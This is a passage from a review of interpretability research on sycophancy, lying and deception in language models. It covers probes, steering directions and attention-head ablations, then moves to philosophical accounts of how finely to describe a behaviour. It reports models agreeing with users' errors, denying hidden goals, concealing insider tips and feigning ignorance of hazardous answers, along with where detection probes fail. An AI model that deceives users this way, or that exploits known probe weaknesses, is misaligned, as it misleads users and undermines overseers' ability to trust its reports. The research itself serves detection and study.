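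Excessive praise is therefore also relational, although the praise is visible in the text. A cause that makes a model praise people more could explain why it flatters the professor without explaining why it fails to distinguish the professor from the child.

### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Other work in 2026 examines the model before it answers, when a cause of agreement should already be present. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user suggested a wrong option. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt in the run without the user's opinion and patched them into the run with it.

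In Llama 3.1 8B, the patch began to restore the right answer at about layer 12. In a comparison with no opinion in the prompt, swapping the letters of two options changed the correct answer, and patching had no noticeable effect before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore seems to reach this position several layers before the model selects an answer.

Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to a small set of attention heads in the earlier layers. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement, while accuracy on questions without an opinion hardly fell. The accuracy result matters because an intervention that impaired the model's recall of the answer would cause mistakes without changing how much it defers. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

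Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the model wrote a free-form answer, when the user objected in a later turn, and when the user described an answer without using any of its words. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four were the same, and several of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. "Adopts the user's stated answer" may therefore have one cause across many wordings, while "abandons a correct answer" has at least two causes.

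These experiments used only false opinions. If the heads carry true opinions in the same way, they would explain why the model follows the user's opinion in general, and the result would be sycophantic only when the opinion was false.

### Do different kinds of sycophancy share a cause?

The answer may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving way on a fact with abandoning a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for the two had a cosine of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was −0.11, and steering with the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, compared with 19 for the factual direction.

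A remedy for one kind of sycophancy can also have little effect on another. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested a pruning method that reduces sycophancy. In Llama 3.1 8B, pruning lowered the rate at which the model explicitly validated users from 88 to 83 per cent on one set of prompts but raised it from 88 to 90 per cent on another.

Separate directions in a model are not always separate causes of its behaviour. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a Gemma 2 model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Probes distinguished these motives perfectly from layer 14 onwards, and with 96.7 per cent accuracy when only the situation suggested the motive. But removing the directions specific to each motive barely changed the output, and the three motives shared a dominant direction and most of their attention heads.

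Even finding a direction that predicts whether a model will give way can be difficult. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) compared cases where a model gave way with cases where it held firm on the same question, using activations from before the reply. In an early sample from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction scored an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to find it but only 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama 3.2 1B. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had objected. Larger models may differ, but the result shows why a direction needs testing on questions not used to find it.

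*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for a more widely shared cause. Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they responded to correct and incorrect opinions from users, and again by how differently they responded to true and false statements. Across twelve models, a median of 67 per cent of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that these models detect the error and agree anyway.

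Chen and colleagues object that heads found by comparing correct with incorrect opinions probably track truth rather than the opinion itself. The two findings are compatible. The heads Chen and colleagues found may make the model more likely to give the user's answer, while those Pandey found may make it less likely to do so when that answer is false. Sycophantic agreement would then depend on the relative strength of these effects, much as in the model with two quantities.

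The restraint may not extend to agreement on matters of opinion. Pandey found that many of the same heads responded to contested questions with no factual answer, but along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. Disabling these heads had small and inconsistent effects.

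## Lying and deceiving as one behaviour or several

A model that endorses a user's mistake when it could have corrected the mistake is lying under some definitions but not others. Research on lying and deception covers at least three behaviours: saying something false, saying something the model represents as false, and saying something to make someone believe a falsehood.

| Situation | False | Represented as false | Meant to create a false belief |
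|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed, but the model has an old timetable | Yes | No | No |
| The model knows the museum is closed and is writing dialogue for a story | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model knows the museum is closed and wants the user to waste a journey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model wants the user to waste a journey, but is wrong in thinking the museum is closed | No | Yes | Yes |
| The museum is open, but the model knows that the exhibition the user wants to see has ended and hopes she will come anyway | No | No | Yes |

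These are a mistake, a piece of fiction, a deceptive lie, a lie that happens to be true and a misleading truth. None of the three effects guarantees either of the others, so what causes one need not cause the others.

Researchers' definitions of lying and deception cover different cases. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use "knowing falsehood" for any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. That definition includes true statements meant to mislead and excludes false statements made only as part of a story. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) count withholding information as deceptive only if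 there is evidence that the model was trying to give someone a false impression or to leave one in place.

### Evidence of an aim

A reply can look deceptive without any aim to deceive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and then deny having done so, though it doesn't choose the denial for its effect on anyone. Random token sampling in a language model can have a similar result. When Shkolnikov asked models about an equipment log, sampling sometimes produced the false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher probability.

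Shkolnikov tested whether models aim to mislead by varying what the listener knew. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading agent that had acted on a secret tip. Its manager then asked whether it had received non-public information. If she already knew about the tip, a denial could not mislead her. The preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when she did not know than when she did. These differences came mostly from positively worded questions, and with negatively worded ones they were only 8 points and 1 point.

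This intervention was on the prompt, not on activations. It is evidence that the listener's knowledge affects the reply, which a mistake or a random choice would not explain, but it does not identify the internal variable responsible.

### Probes for different kinds of deception

If all deception had a single internal cause, a probe trained on one kind might also detect the others. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained a general probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true. They also trained other probes with different instructions, including 16 that targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies.

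The probes were tested on ten datasets of the model's own replies and scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The general probe averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen using separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know. The general probe scored 0.374 there, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies, while a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

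The figure of 0.797 is too high, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the matched probes after seeing the results. The highest of 16 noisy scores will usually beat a general probe even if all 16 measure the same thing. They therefore ran a check on examples that a model had generated for each kind of deception, so they knew the kind in advance. Matching still helped, but unevenly. The matched probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds and was among the top three for eight, when chance would put it there for about three.

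The 16 kinds probably do not have 16 separate signals. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, scored the same replies very similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probes detect a smaller number of directions for deceptive intent.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found even larger differences between kinds of lie. They tested a linear probe in Mistral Small 3.1 on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models wrote. For comparison, they trained a new probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half, reading activations after a follow-up question about deception.

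| What the model does | Why it counts as lying | AUC of the one probe | AUC of a probe trained on that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince the user of something untrue about itself | It says otherwise when nobody asks it to pretend | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | It uses this knowledge in other tests | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | It picks the right one in a harmless context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
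| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | It has shown that it knows | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that activations carry information about every kind of lie, so the single probe failed because it measured the wrong thing. But both studies only read activations. Different probes may work best for different lies because the lies have different causes, or because one cause has different side effects in different conversations.

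### Deceiving with and without an instruction

Many experiments tell a model to deceive, although the main worry about deployed models is that they will deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. Others gave it only an incentive to deceive, and a second model judged whether it had deceived.

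Luikham first compared activations over the tokens of the reply. The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where unrelated directions would have about 0.01. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed replies with 98 per cent accuracy. The best probe trained on instructed replies classified spontaneous ones with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 93 per cent for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on instructed replies could not distinguish kinds of spontaneous deception, and correctly classified only 16 per cent of fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions.

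Luikham also intervened by adding each direction. The table gives the judge's average score, from 0 to 100, for the relevant kind of deception under each intervention.

| Prompt and kind of deception | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to fabricate | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to omit | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
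| Told to be honest, omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Each direction therefore causes deception in the setting it did not come from, which is better evidence of a shared cause than the overlap between probes. This evidence is not conclusive, because two separate variables can produce the same behaviour, as danger and inability could both lead to refusal. Steering also disturbs the model in other ways. When Luikham subtracted directions from runs that had produced spontaneous fabrications, the two deception directions made 97 and 86 per cent of the replies honest, but random directions also made 35 per cent honest.

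In this experiment, spontaneous deception gave better probes for detection than instructed deception did, but instructed deception usually gave better steering directions. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the reply began, even though a probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53 per cent of the time at that position, where guessing gives 50.

These results are compatible. Pushing activations along a direction may produce deception even if the unsteered model's position on it hardly differs between the conversations where it deceives and those where it doesn't. The direction would then not explain why the unsteered model deceived in some conversations and not others. Similarly, turning up a radio's volume knob makes it louder, but if nobody has touched the knob all day, its setting does not explain why one song was louder than another.

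### Attention heads involved in lying

Two other interventions support the view that lying and deceiving have a common cause. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a test on questions that a model rarely got wrong but nearly always answered falsely when told to lie. Setting the outputs of 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced false answers to about the rate of its ordinary errors. These heads might produce lies in general, or they might only pass on the instruction to lie, in which case removing them would not affect spontaneous lies.

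In work on sycophancy, Pandey found attention heads that respond both to users' errors and to false statements. Pandey also patched heads one at a time, from runs with the right answer into runs with a wrong one. In three models of up to eight billion parameters, the heads' effects on sycophancy and on lying correlated at between 0.49 and 0.93, although the two tests used different content. The behaviours seem to share components, but a head that carries the right answer would matter in both tests even if sycophancy and lying had different causes.

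### A signature across families of models

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) argues that lying has a common signature. Nyoma asked small models simple factual questions and kept the questions they answered correctly when asked plainly but wrongly when playing a character in a story or bluffing in a game. Activations cannot be compared directly across models, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts.

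A probe trained on one family of models could then detect lies in another, with a mean AUC of 0.933 across three families. When both the family and the way of eliciting the lie changed, the mean was still 0.821. Prompt length may explain part of this transfer, since the prompts that elicited lies were longer. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 remained good, at 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, perhaps because Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the padding.

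Nyoma also tried to separate lies from mistakes. One copy of GPT-2 learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how far the activations spread beyond their main directions:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

Each singular value measures the strength of one independent pattern in the activations, so a higher residual rank means more of the activity lies outside the eight strongest patterns. The residual rank was 0.165 when the first copy gave a wrong answer after the trigger, 0.076 when it answered correctly, and 0.077 when the other copy gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output. However, only the lying prompts contained the trigger, which may itself have raised the residual rank.

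All of this evidence comes from reading activations, and the only intervention test failed. Adding the lying direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B never produced a plausible false answer in eight attempts, and subtracting it from lies never brought back the true answer. The model is far smaller than the one Luikham steered successfully, so the failure may not generalise. Still, Nyoma's probe has only been shown to detect a sign of lying, not yet a cause.

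### The same denial as a lie and as the truth

A probe might also pick up the way models word their lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Geometry of Lies*, using replies with identical wording. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is under no pressure to lie. By that definition, "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model has shown that it knows.

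They compared two kinds of direction. A persona direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive roles and when it plays honest ones. Their knowledge direction comes from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, such as those about unrecorded details of real places, each followed by the same scripted denial. In Llama 3.3 70B, their main persona direction averaged an AUC of 0.899 over five sets from Liars' Bench, compared with 0.778 for an ordinary probe. The main persona direction averaged only 0.441 in Qwen2.5 72B, so the apparent common signature in Llama did not carry over to that model.

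The persona directions did much worse when lies and honest denials used the same words. The table compares the highest AUC of any persona direction with the upper end of the range for random directions.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper end for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
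| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

Al Zami and colleagues conclude that persona directions mostly follow the wording of a denial. The knowledge direction does better in three of the four models, but the margin in Qwen is narrow and the Gemma test included only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction may respond to some other difference between the questions.

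Even if this direction does track whether the model knows the answer, that would not make knowledge the cause of the lie. A model that knows the answer and gives it should have the same position along the direction. The denial is a lie because the model knows the answer, but something else must explain why the model denied knowing it.

A small experiment suggests that adding the persona direction to Llama makes it conceal more. In 27 scenarios with an awkward fact to hide, its average disclosure fell from 0.48 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. Two random directions had no such effect. But the replies also took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may have worked by changing the model's style of speaking.

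### Whether the definitions explain the disagreement

| Study | What counted as lying or deceiving | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Varied over ten datasets, including lying on instruction, lying under pressure and hiding abilities | Reading only |
| Luikham | Following an instruction to deceive, or fabricating or omitting according to a judge | Reading and intervening |
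| Nyoma | A wrong answer in a story or game to a question the model otherwise gets right | Reading, with a failed intervention |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Contradicting what the model says when under no pressure | Reading, with a small intervention |

The definitions explain much of the disagreement between *Rift* and Natarajan and colleagues. All the lies in *Rift* are short false answers that the prompt invites. Natarajan and colleagues had one similar dataset, in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, and their general probe scored 0.984 on it. The probe did badly on lies told under social pressure and on hidden abilities, neither of which *Rift* tested.

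A definition of lying can reverse the usual labels. In one experiment by Ying and colleagues, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user would therefore expect false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. This would be expected if the probe had partly learned to detect truth and label it as lying.

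However, Al Zami and colleagues applied the same definition to four models and still found a general signature in some but not in Qwen, so the models themselves may differ in how much their lies have in common.

### Labels that assume beliefs and aims

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers cannot yet label examples of strategic deception with confidence, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants. They distinguish several levels of deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its appearance, which it cannot control. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. To test this, researchers need to change what the target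 believes and see whether the behaviour changes, as Shkolnikov did with the manager.

Role-play makes a model's aim harder to establish. One MASK prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents and has the President ask whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and included stage directions about its rigid posture. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but it reads like fiction. Gemini also dropped such roles almost every time someone told it to stop role-playing.

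A prompt may also change what the model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, and they think its view of its identity may have genuinely changed. If so, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie. Some cases may fall in between. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), adopting a persona only partly shifts a model's internal representation of what is true.

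Asking the model later does not always reveal what it believed. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked afterwards, they named options across the whole range. Every run had been in exactly the same state before the question, so there had been no particular choice to report.

Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants. They are often unsure of both what a language model believes and what it wants, so the same action fits many combinations of the two.

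Smith and colleagues add that better labels might not reveal a common cause. They expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, though they treat this as a question for experiments. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, but the program may not represent them internally, because it finds each move by a general search. Deceiving the user could likewise be a real and predictable pattern in a model's behaviour without any single internal variable that produces it.

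### Knowing falsehoods as a narrower target

Hollinsworth and colleagues offer the best reply, which is to study a narrower effect, the knowing falsehood. This requires a belief but no aim to mislead, so responses can be labelled without determining what the model wants. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model reliably says it once they remove a pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it. Follow-up questions extend the method to hidden actions. If a model has secretly done something the user did not request and answers "No" when asked whether it did any such thing, that answer is a knowing falsehood.

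They trained probes on 163,016 conversations. In nearly all of these, the text alone shows whether the last reply is false. They then tested the probes on cases where the text could not show this. Two versions of one model denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. Two versions of a model could differ in other ways, so a comparison within each version is more informative. For each of eight versions, they compared denials of the goal it had with denials of goals it lacked. The AUC was at least 0.90 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

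This is good evidence that one detector can cover many kinds of knowing falsehood. It also suggests that simpler probes transfer poorly partly because their training data was narrow. But the evidence comes only from reading activations. The probe in these tests is a small transformer that takes input from many layers and tokens, and its training data came from 28 sources, so it could be combining several separate signals that have no common cause.

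The narrower target does not remove the problem of belief either. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight versions to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona that free users meet may believe it has no hidden goal, which would make its denials honest. If it does know about the goal, the probe is missing nearly all of its lies. The probe's score cannot show which explanation is right, because checking the score requires knowing what the model believes.

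## Standards for choosing how finely to describe a behaviour

Hollinsworth and colleagues studied knowing falsehoods largely because they could label them without inferring a model's goals. Ease of labelling is a sensible reason to choose a description, but it doesn't show that the description is good for explaining anything. The rule for finding proportionate causes doesn't help choose a description either, because it applies to any effect, including "opens with 'I cannot' or 'Sure'". A researcher could instead treat tokens as basic, start from a known cause or a decision she has to make, or revise her descriptions as she learns about mechanisms.

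### Tokens first

At each step, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token and nothing else. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. The probability of refusal is then a sum:

P(refusal) = sum of P(reply) over every reply that refuses

Someone who could explain all the token probabilities could also explain the refusal rate, given a definition of "refusal". Researchers can read token probabilities directly from the model, but someone has to judge whether a reply is a refusal, and the people who labelled refusals for Joad and colleagues disagreed on up to a tenth of the replies.

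The claim does not hold for lies and correct answers. Whether a reply counts as either depends on the question, the facts or what the model knows, so token probabilities alone do not determine how often they occur. The sum is correct for refusals, but it has too many terms to compute. Even if a model had only two plausible tokens at each step, it could write more than a million different replies of 20 tokens.

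In practice, researchers trace a few replies. Suppose one of them traces, without error, how a model produced every token of "I can't help with that". Her account entails that the model refused, but it may not show what the refusal depended on, because the model might still have refused in different words if the causes she traced had been different. Attribution graphs can have the same limitation. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends the view that an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed what it explains. By that standard, the researcher has explained the wording much better than the refusal.

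Someone who defends explaining behaviour at the level of tokens can answer that the researcher should trace all the replies. A complete map from internal states to reply probabilities would show exactly which changes turn refusal into compliance. Similarly, a list of Sophie the pigeon's responses to every shade contains the same information as "she pecks at red things". According to Blanchard, Woodward came to see no deep reason to prefer the short version to the list, though Blanchard is not entirely convinced.

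This answer works for a complete list, but nobody has a complete list for a language model. Having traced a few replies is more like knowing that Sophie pecked at scarlet and crimson. Nobody can use those replies to predict other refusals until someone decides what the replies have in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes prediction on new examples in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, and adds that a lower level of description is not automatically better.

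### Fitting the effect to a cause

Researchers sometimes start with a cause and ask what effects it has. They may find a direction and steer with it to see what it does, much as medical researchers test a drug to learn its effects, including side effects. Eberhardt and colleagues call this the effect-of-cause question and argue that proportionality does not answer it. Suppose someone asks what the scarlet colour of Sophie's target causes. Scarlet is too specific to be proportionate to pecking, so someone who accepted only proportionate pairs of cause and effect might have to answer "nothing", although Sophie reliably pecks at scarlet targets.

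Their own answer still requires the cause to have definite effects, and among the effects that meet this requirement, they choose the most specific. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, she also touches it. The target's being scarlet is enough to cause both, but pecking is the better answer because it is more specific. For causes, they instead choose the most general one that has definite effects.

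In the example with four openings, one cause groups x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. The exact opening is too specific an effect for this cause, because "I cannot" has probability 0.7 under x₁ and 0.2 under x₂. x₁ and x₂ agree only if we merge "I cannot" with "Sorry", and x₃ and x₄ agree only if we merge "I can" with "Sure". The most specific effect that passes is therefore a familiar one, whether the model refuses, and we did not have to assume that refusal was important.

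But the same procedure, applied to the cause that groups x₁ with x₄, gives the effect "opens with 'I cannot' or 'Sure'". The method can fit an effect to a cause, but researchers still need a reason to study that cause.

Even the most specific effect may include distinctions that the cause cannot influence. Eberhardt and colleagues illustrate this with a cause that has three values and an effect that has four outcomes.

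| Value of the cause | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Under c₁, neither e₃ nor e₄ ever happens. Under c₂ and c₃, e₃ is twice as likely as e₄, so if one of the two happened, the probability that it was e₃ is two-thirds under either cause. Eberhardt and colleagues therefore suggest an optional further step that merges e₃ and e₄ into one outcome, with probability 0 under c₁, 0.9 under c₂ and 0.3 under c₃. This step merges two outcomes if changing the cause always multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Here, moving from c₂ to c₃ divides both by three.

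Suppose instead that c₃ gave e₃ a probability of 0.1 and e₄ a probability of 0.2. The merged outcome would still have probability 0.3, but merging would now hide a difference the cause makes, because e₃ would be more likely than e₄ under c₂ but less likely under c₃.

The same test applies to refusals. If strengthening a direction triples the probabilities of both "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that", the direction does not affect the choice between them. But Joad and colleagues' directions changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing, so "refuses" is too coarse a description of their effect, and "refuses, citing harm" is better.

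There may also be no single best way to describe the effect. Suppose one value of a cause covers two internal states, and each state gives four kinds of reply these probabilities. The numbers are from Eberhardt and colleagues, and the labels are added for illustration.

| State | Polite refusal | Blunt refusal | Polite help | Blunt help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

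The four-way description fails because the two states differ in the probability they give to every outcome. "Refuses or helps" passes because both states give 0.5 to each option, and "polite or blunt" passes for the same reason. Neither of these two descriptions is a coarser version of the other, and the only description more specific than both is the four-way one, which fails. The account therefore gives no reason to describe the behaviour in terms of refusal rather than politeness.

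When there is a tie, someone who only wants to know what a cause does can report both effects, as researchers would in a drug trial, but someone who needs one description has to find another reason for choosing. Searching for the candidates is also hard when the outcomes are whole replies. Eberhardt and colleagues call how to do this efficiently an open and difficult question.

They also mention merging outcomes to make the effect certain. Merging e₂, e₃ and e₄ does this, because e₁ always happens under c₁ and never under c₂ or c₃. But c₂ and c₃ then no longer differ in their effects, so the original three-valued cause is more detailed than its effect requires.

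### Fitting the description to a purpose

*On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations* (Kinney, 2018) argues that when causes only change the probabilities of their effects, a more proportionate cause is not generally a more abstract one, in the sense that red is more abstract than scarlet.

Sophie the pigeon pecks at every shade of red, so treating the shades as one cause loses no information about her pecking. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, on the Brains Blog, Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo discuss a measure of proportionality based on how much information, on average, setting the cause gives about the effect. Merging causes never increases this information, and reduces it if their effects differ at all. If one brand of cigarette is slightly more likely than the others to cause cancer, naming the brand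 therefore scores higher, although most people would be content to say that smoking causes cancer.

Kinney would decide how much detail an explanation needs by asking what the extra detail is worth to someone. *Getting the Details Just Right* (2018), a short account for general readers, gives the example of Smith, who sells life insurance, and Jones, a smoker who developed lung cancer. The number of cigarettes Jones smoked is worthless to Smith if she never insures smokers, but she should be willing to pay to know it if she would insure a light smoker. An explanation of the cancer has the right amount of detail for Smith if it includes everything she would pay to know and nothing she considers worthless.

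The value of learning the cause before acting is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with that information than without it. Suppose an operator runs a model that receives harmful requests. The model is in one of three equally common internal states, which lead it to refuse with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The operator can pay someone to check a reply before it goes out, and loses 10 units if the model complies and nobody checks.

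| Cost of a check | Value of knowing the exact state | Value of knowing only whether it is the third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 units | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The expected losses without a check are 0.5, 1 and 9 units. If a check costs 2 units, the operator should check only in the third state, so distinguishing the first two doesn't help her. If it costs 0.8 units, she should also check in the second state but not in the first, so distinguishing 0.95 from 0.90 becomes useful. The better description of the cause therefore depends on the cost of a check, even though the model is the same in both cases.

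Kinney and Watson extend this approach to effects. They merge two outcomes only if the person making the decision is indifferent between them for every value of the cause. In their invented figures on smoking, dying before 50 is as likely as dying after 90, both for non-smokers and for each kind of smoker. Because the ratio of the two probabilities is always 1 to 1, a rule based only on probabilities would merge the outcomes, as would Eberhardt and colleagues' optional step, even though hardly anyone deciding whether to smoke would be indifferent between them.

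Their rule for causes is cruder, putting all the best options in one group and everything else in another. From their figures, not smoking is worth about 1,947 units to the person deciding, smoking Marlboro about 1,772 and smoking another brand about 1,729, so the rule groups the two kinds of smoking together. It would also put an option worth −5,000 in that group. This is reasonable for someone who can always take the best option, but a safety team that may have to settle for the second best needs to know how bad the others are.

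Under this approach, how a team should describe refusals depends on its purpose. A team trying to prevent harm could group polite and blunt refusals together, but should separate both from a reply that begins "I cannot help" and then helps, while a team working on the model's manner should separate polite refusals from blunt ones.

Many philosophers would like a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Laura Franklin-Hall calls this a "holy grail" that nobody has found. Kinney replies that such a standard isn't worth looking for, because nature determines which theories are true and our interests only guide how much detail we use to state the truth.

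This reply answers the worry that people could choose whichever explanation suits them. One of Khindkar and Povarova's interventions removed most of Gemma's stock refusal phrases but few of its refusals and deflections. A developer's interests can determine which of these facts matters more to her, but they can't make it true that the model stopped withholding information.

Woodward, commenting on the Brains Blog, gives a case where a coarse description works regardless of anyone's practical stakes. The temperature and pressure of a dilute gas capture virtually everything about its molecules that affects its other thermodynamic properties. The position of a model's activations along a direction could play the same role for refusal if it captured nearly everything in the activations that affects whether the model refuses. Everyone who wanted to explain refusal would then have a reason to use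 it, whatever decisions they faced.

Woodward also asks how research should proceed if people trade detail against simplicity in different ways. Kinney and Lombrozo's *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* reports some common patterns. In one experiment, participants read about fictional insects that developed blue wings when raised in warm tanks. When 70 per cent of the insects did so whether the warm tank was humid or dry, 36 per cent of participants strictly preferred the general claim about warm tanks to the best claim that also mentioned humidity. When 98 per cent of the insects in one kind of warm tank developed blue wings, only 10 per cent of participants strictly preferred the general claim. In later experiments, participants were more willing to lose detail that had no bearing on a decision. These results describe how people choose a level of detail, which may differ from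 how they should choose it.

### Letting mechanisms correct the labels

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because categories such as memory and attention come from everyday life and may not match how the brain works. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, describe a common strategy for correcting these categories. Researchers split a capacity if they find that two mechanisms produce it, and merge two capacities if they find that one mechanism produces both.

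Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to answer arithmetic questions correctly. He was responding to small head movements that his questioners made unknowingly. "Answers sums correctly" describes both Hans and a child who can add, but few people would want one explanation for both. Describing the two behaviours separately also improves predictions, since Hans should fail if he cannot see anyone who knows the answer.

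This strategy bases labels on how a system works as well as on what people find natural or useful. It gives mixed results for refusal. When Joad and colleagues neutralised Gemma's direction for safety refusals, many more of the other refusals remained than of the safety refusals. This is a reason to split refusal into at least two behaviours, although the different kinds of refusal also shared many features, which favours keeping them together.

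Francken and colleagues explain that such evidence cannot settle the matter alone, because no two mechanisms are identical in every detail and someone has to decide which differences count. The spins of neighbouring electrons line up in lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets, but different processes align them. Whether these are one kind of mechanism or three depends on how much detail we include, which should depend on what we are trying to explain. The argument is therefore circular, because researchers turned to mechanisms to decide what to explain.

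A similar problem arises over where a mechanism ends. An electromagnet's power supply could be counted as part of the mechanism or as a background condition. In a language model, a late step can fail to express a refusal that earlier layers have computed. Suppose two models recognise harm in the same way but differ in this late step. Whether they refuse by the same mechanism depends on whether we count the step as part of it. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that deciding which mechanisms define a kind always depends partly on convention.

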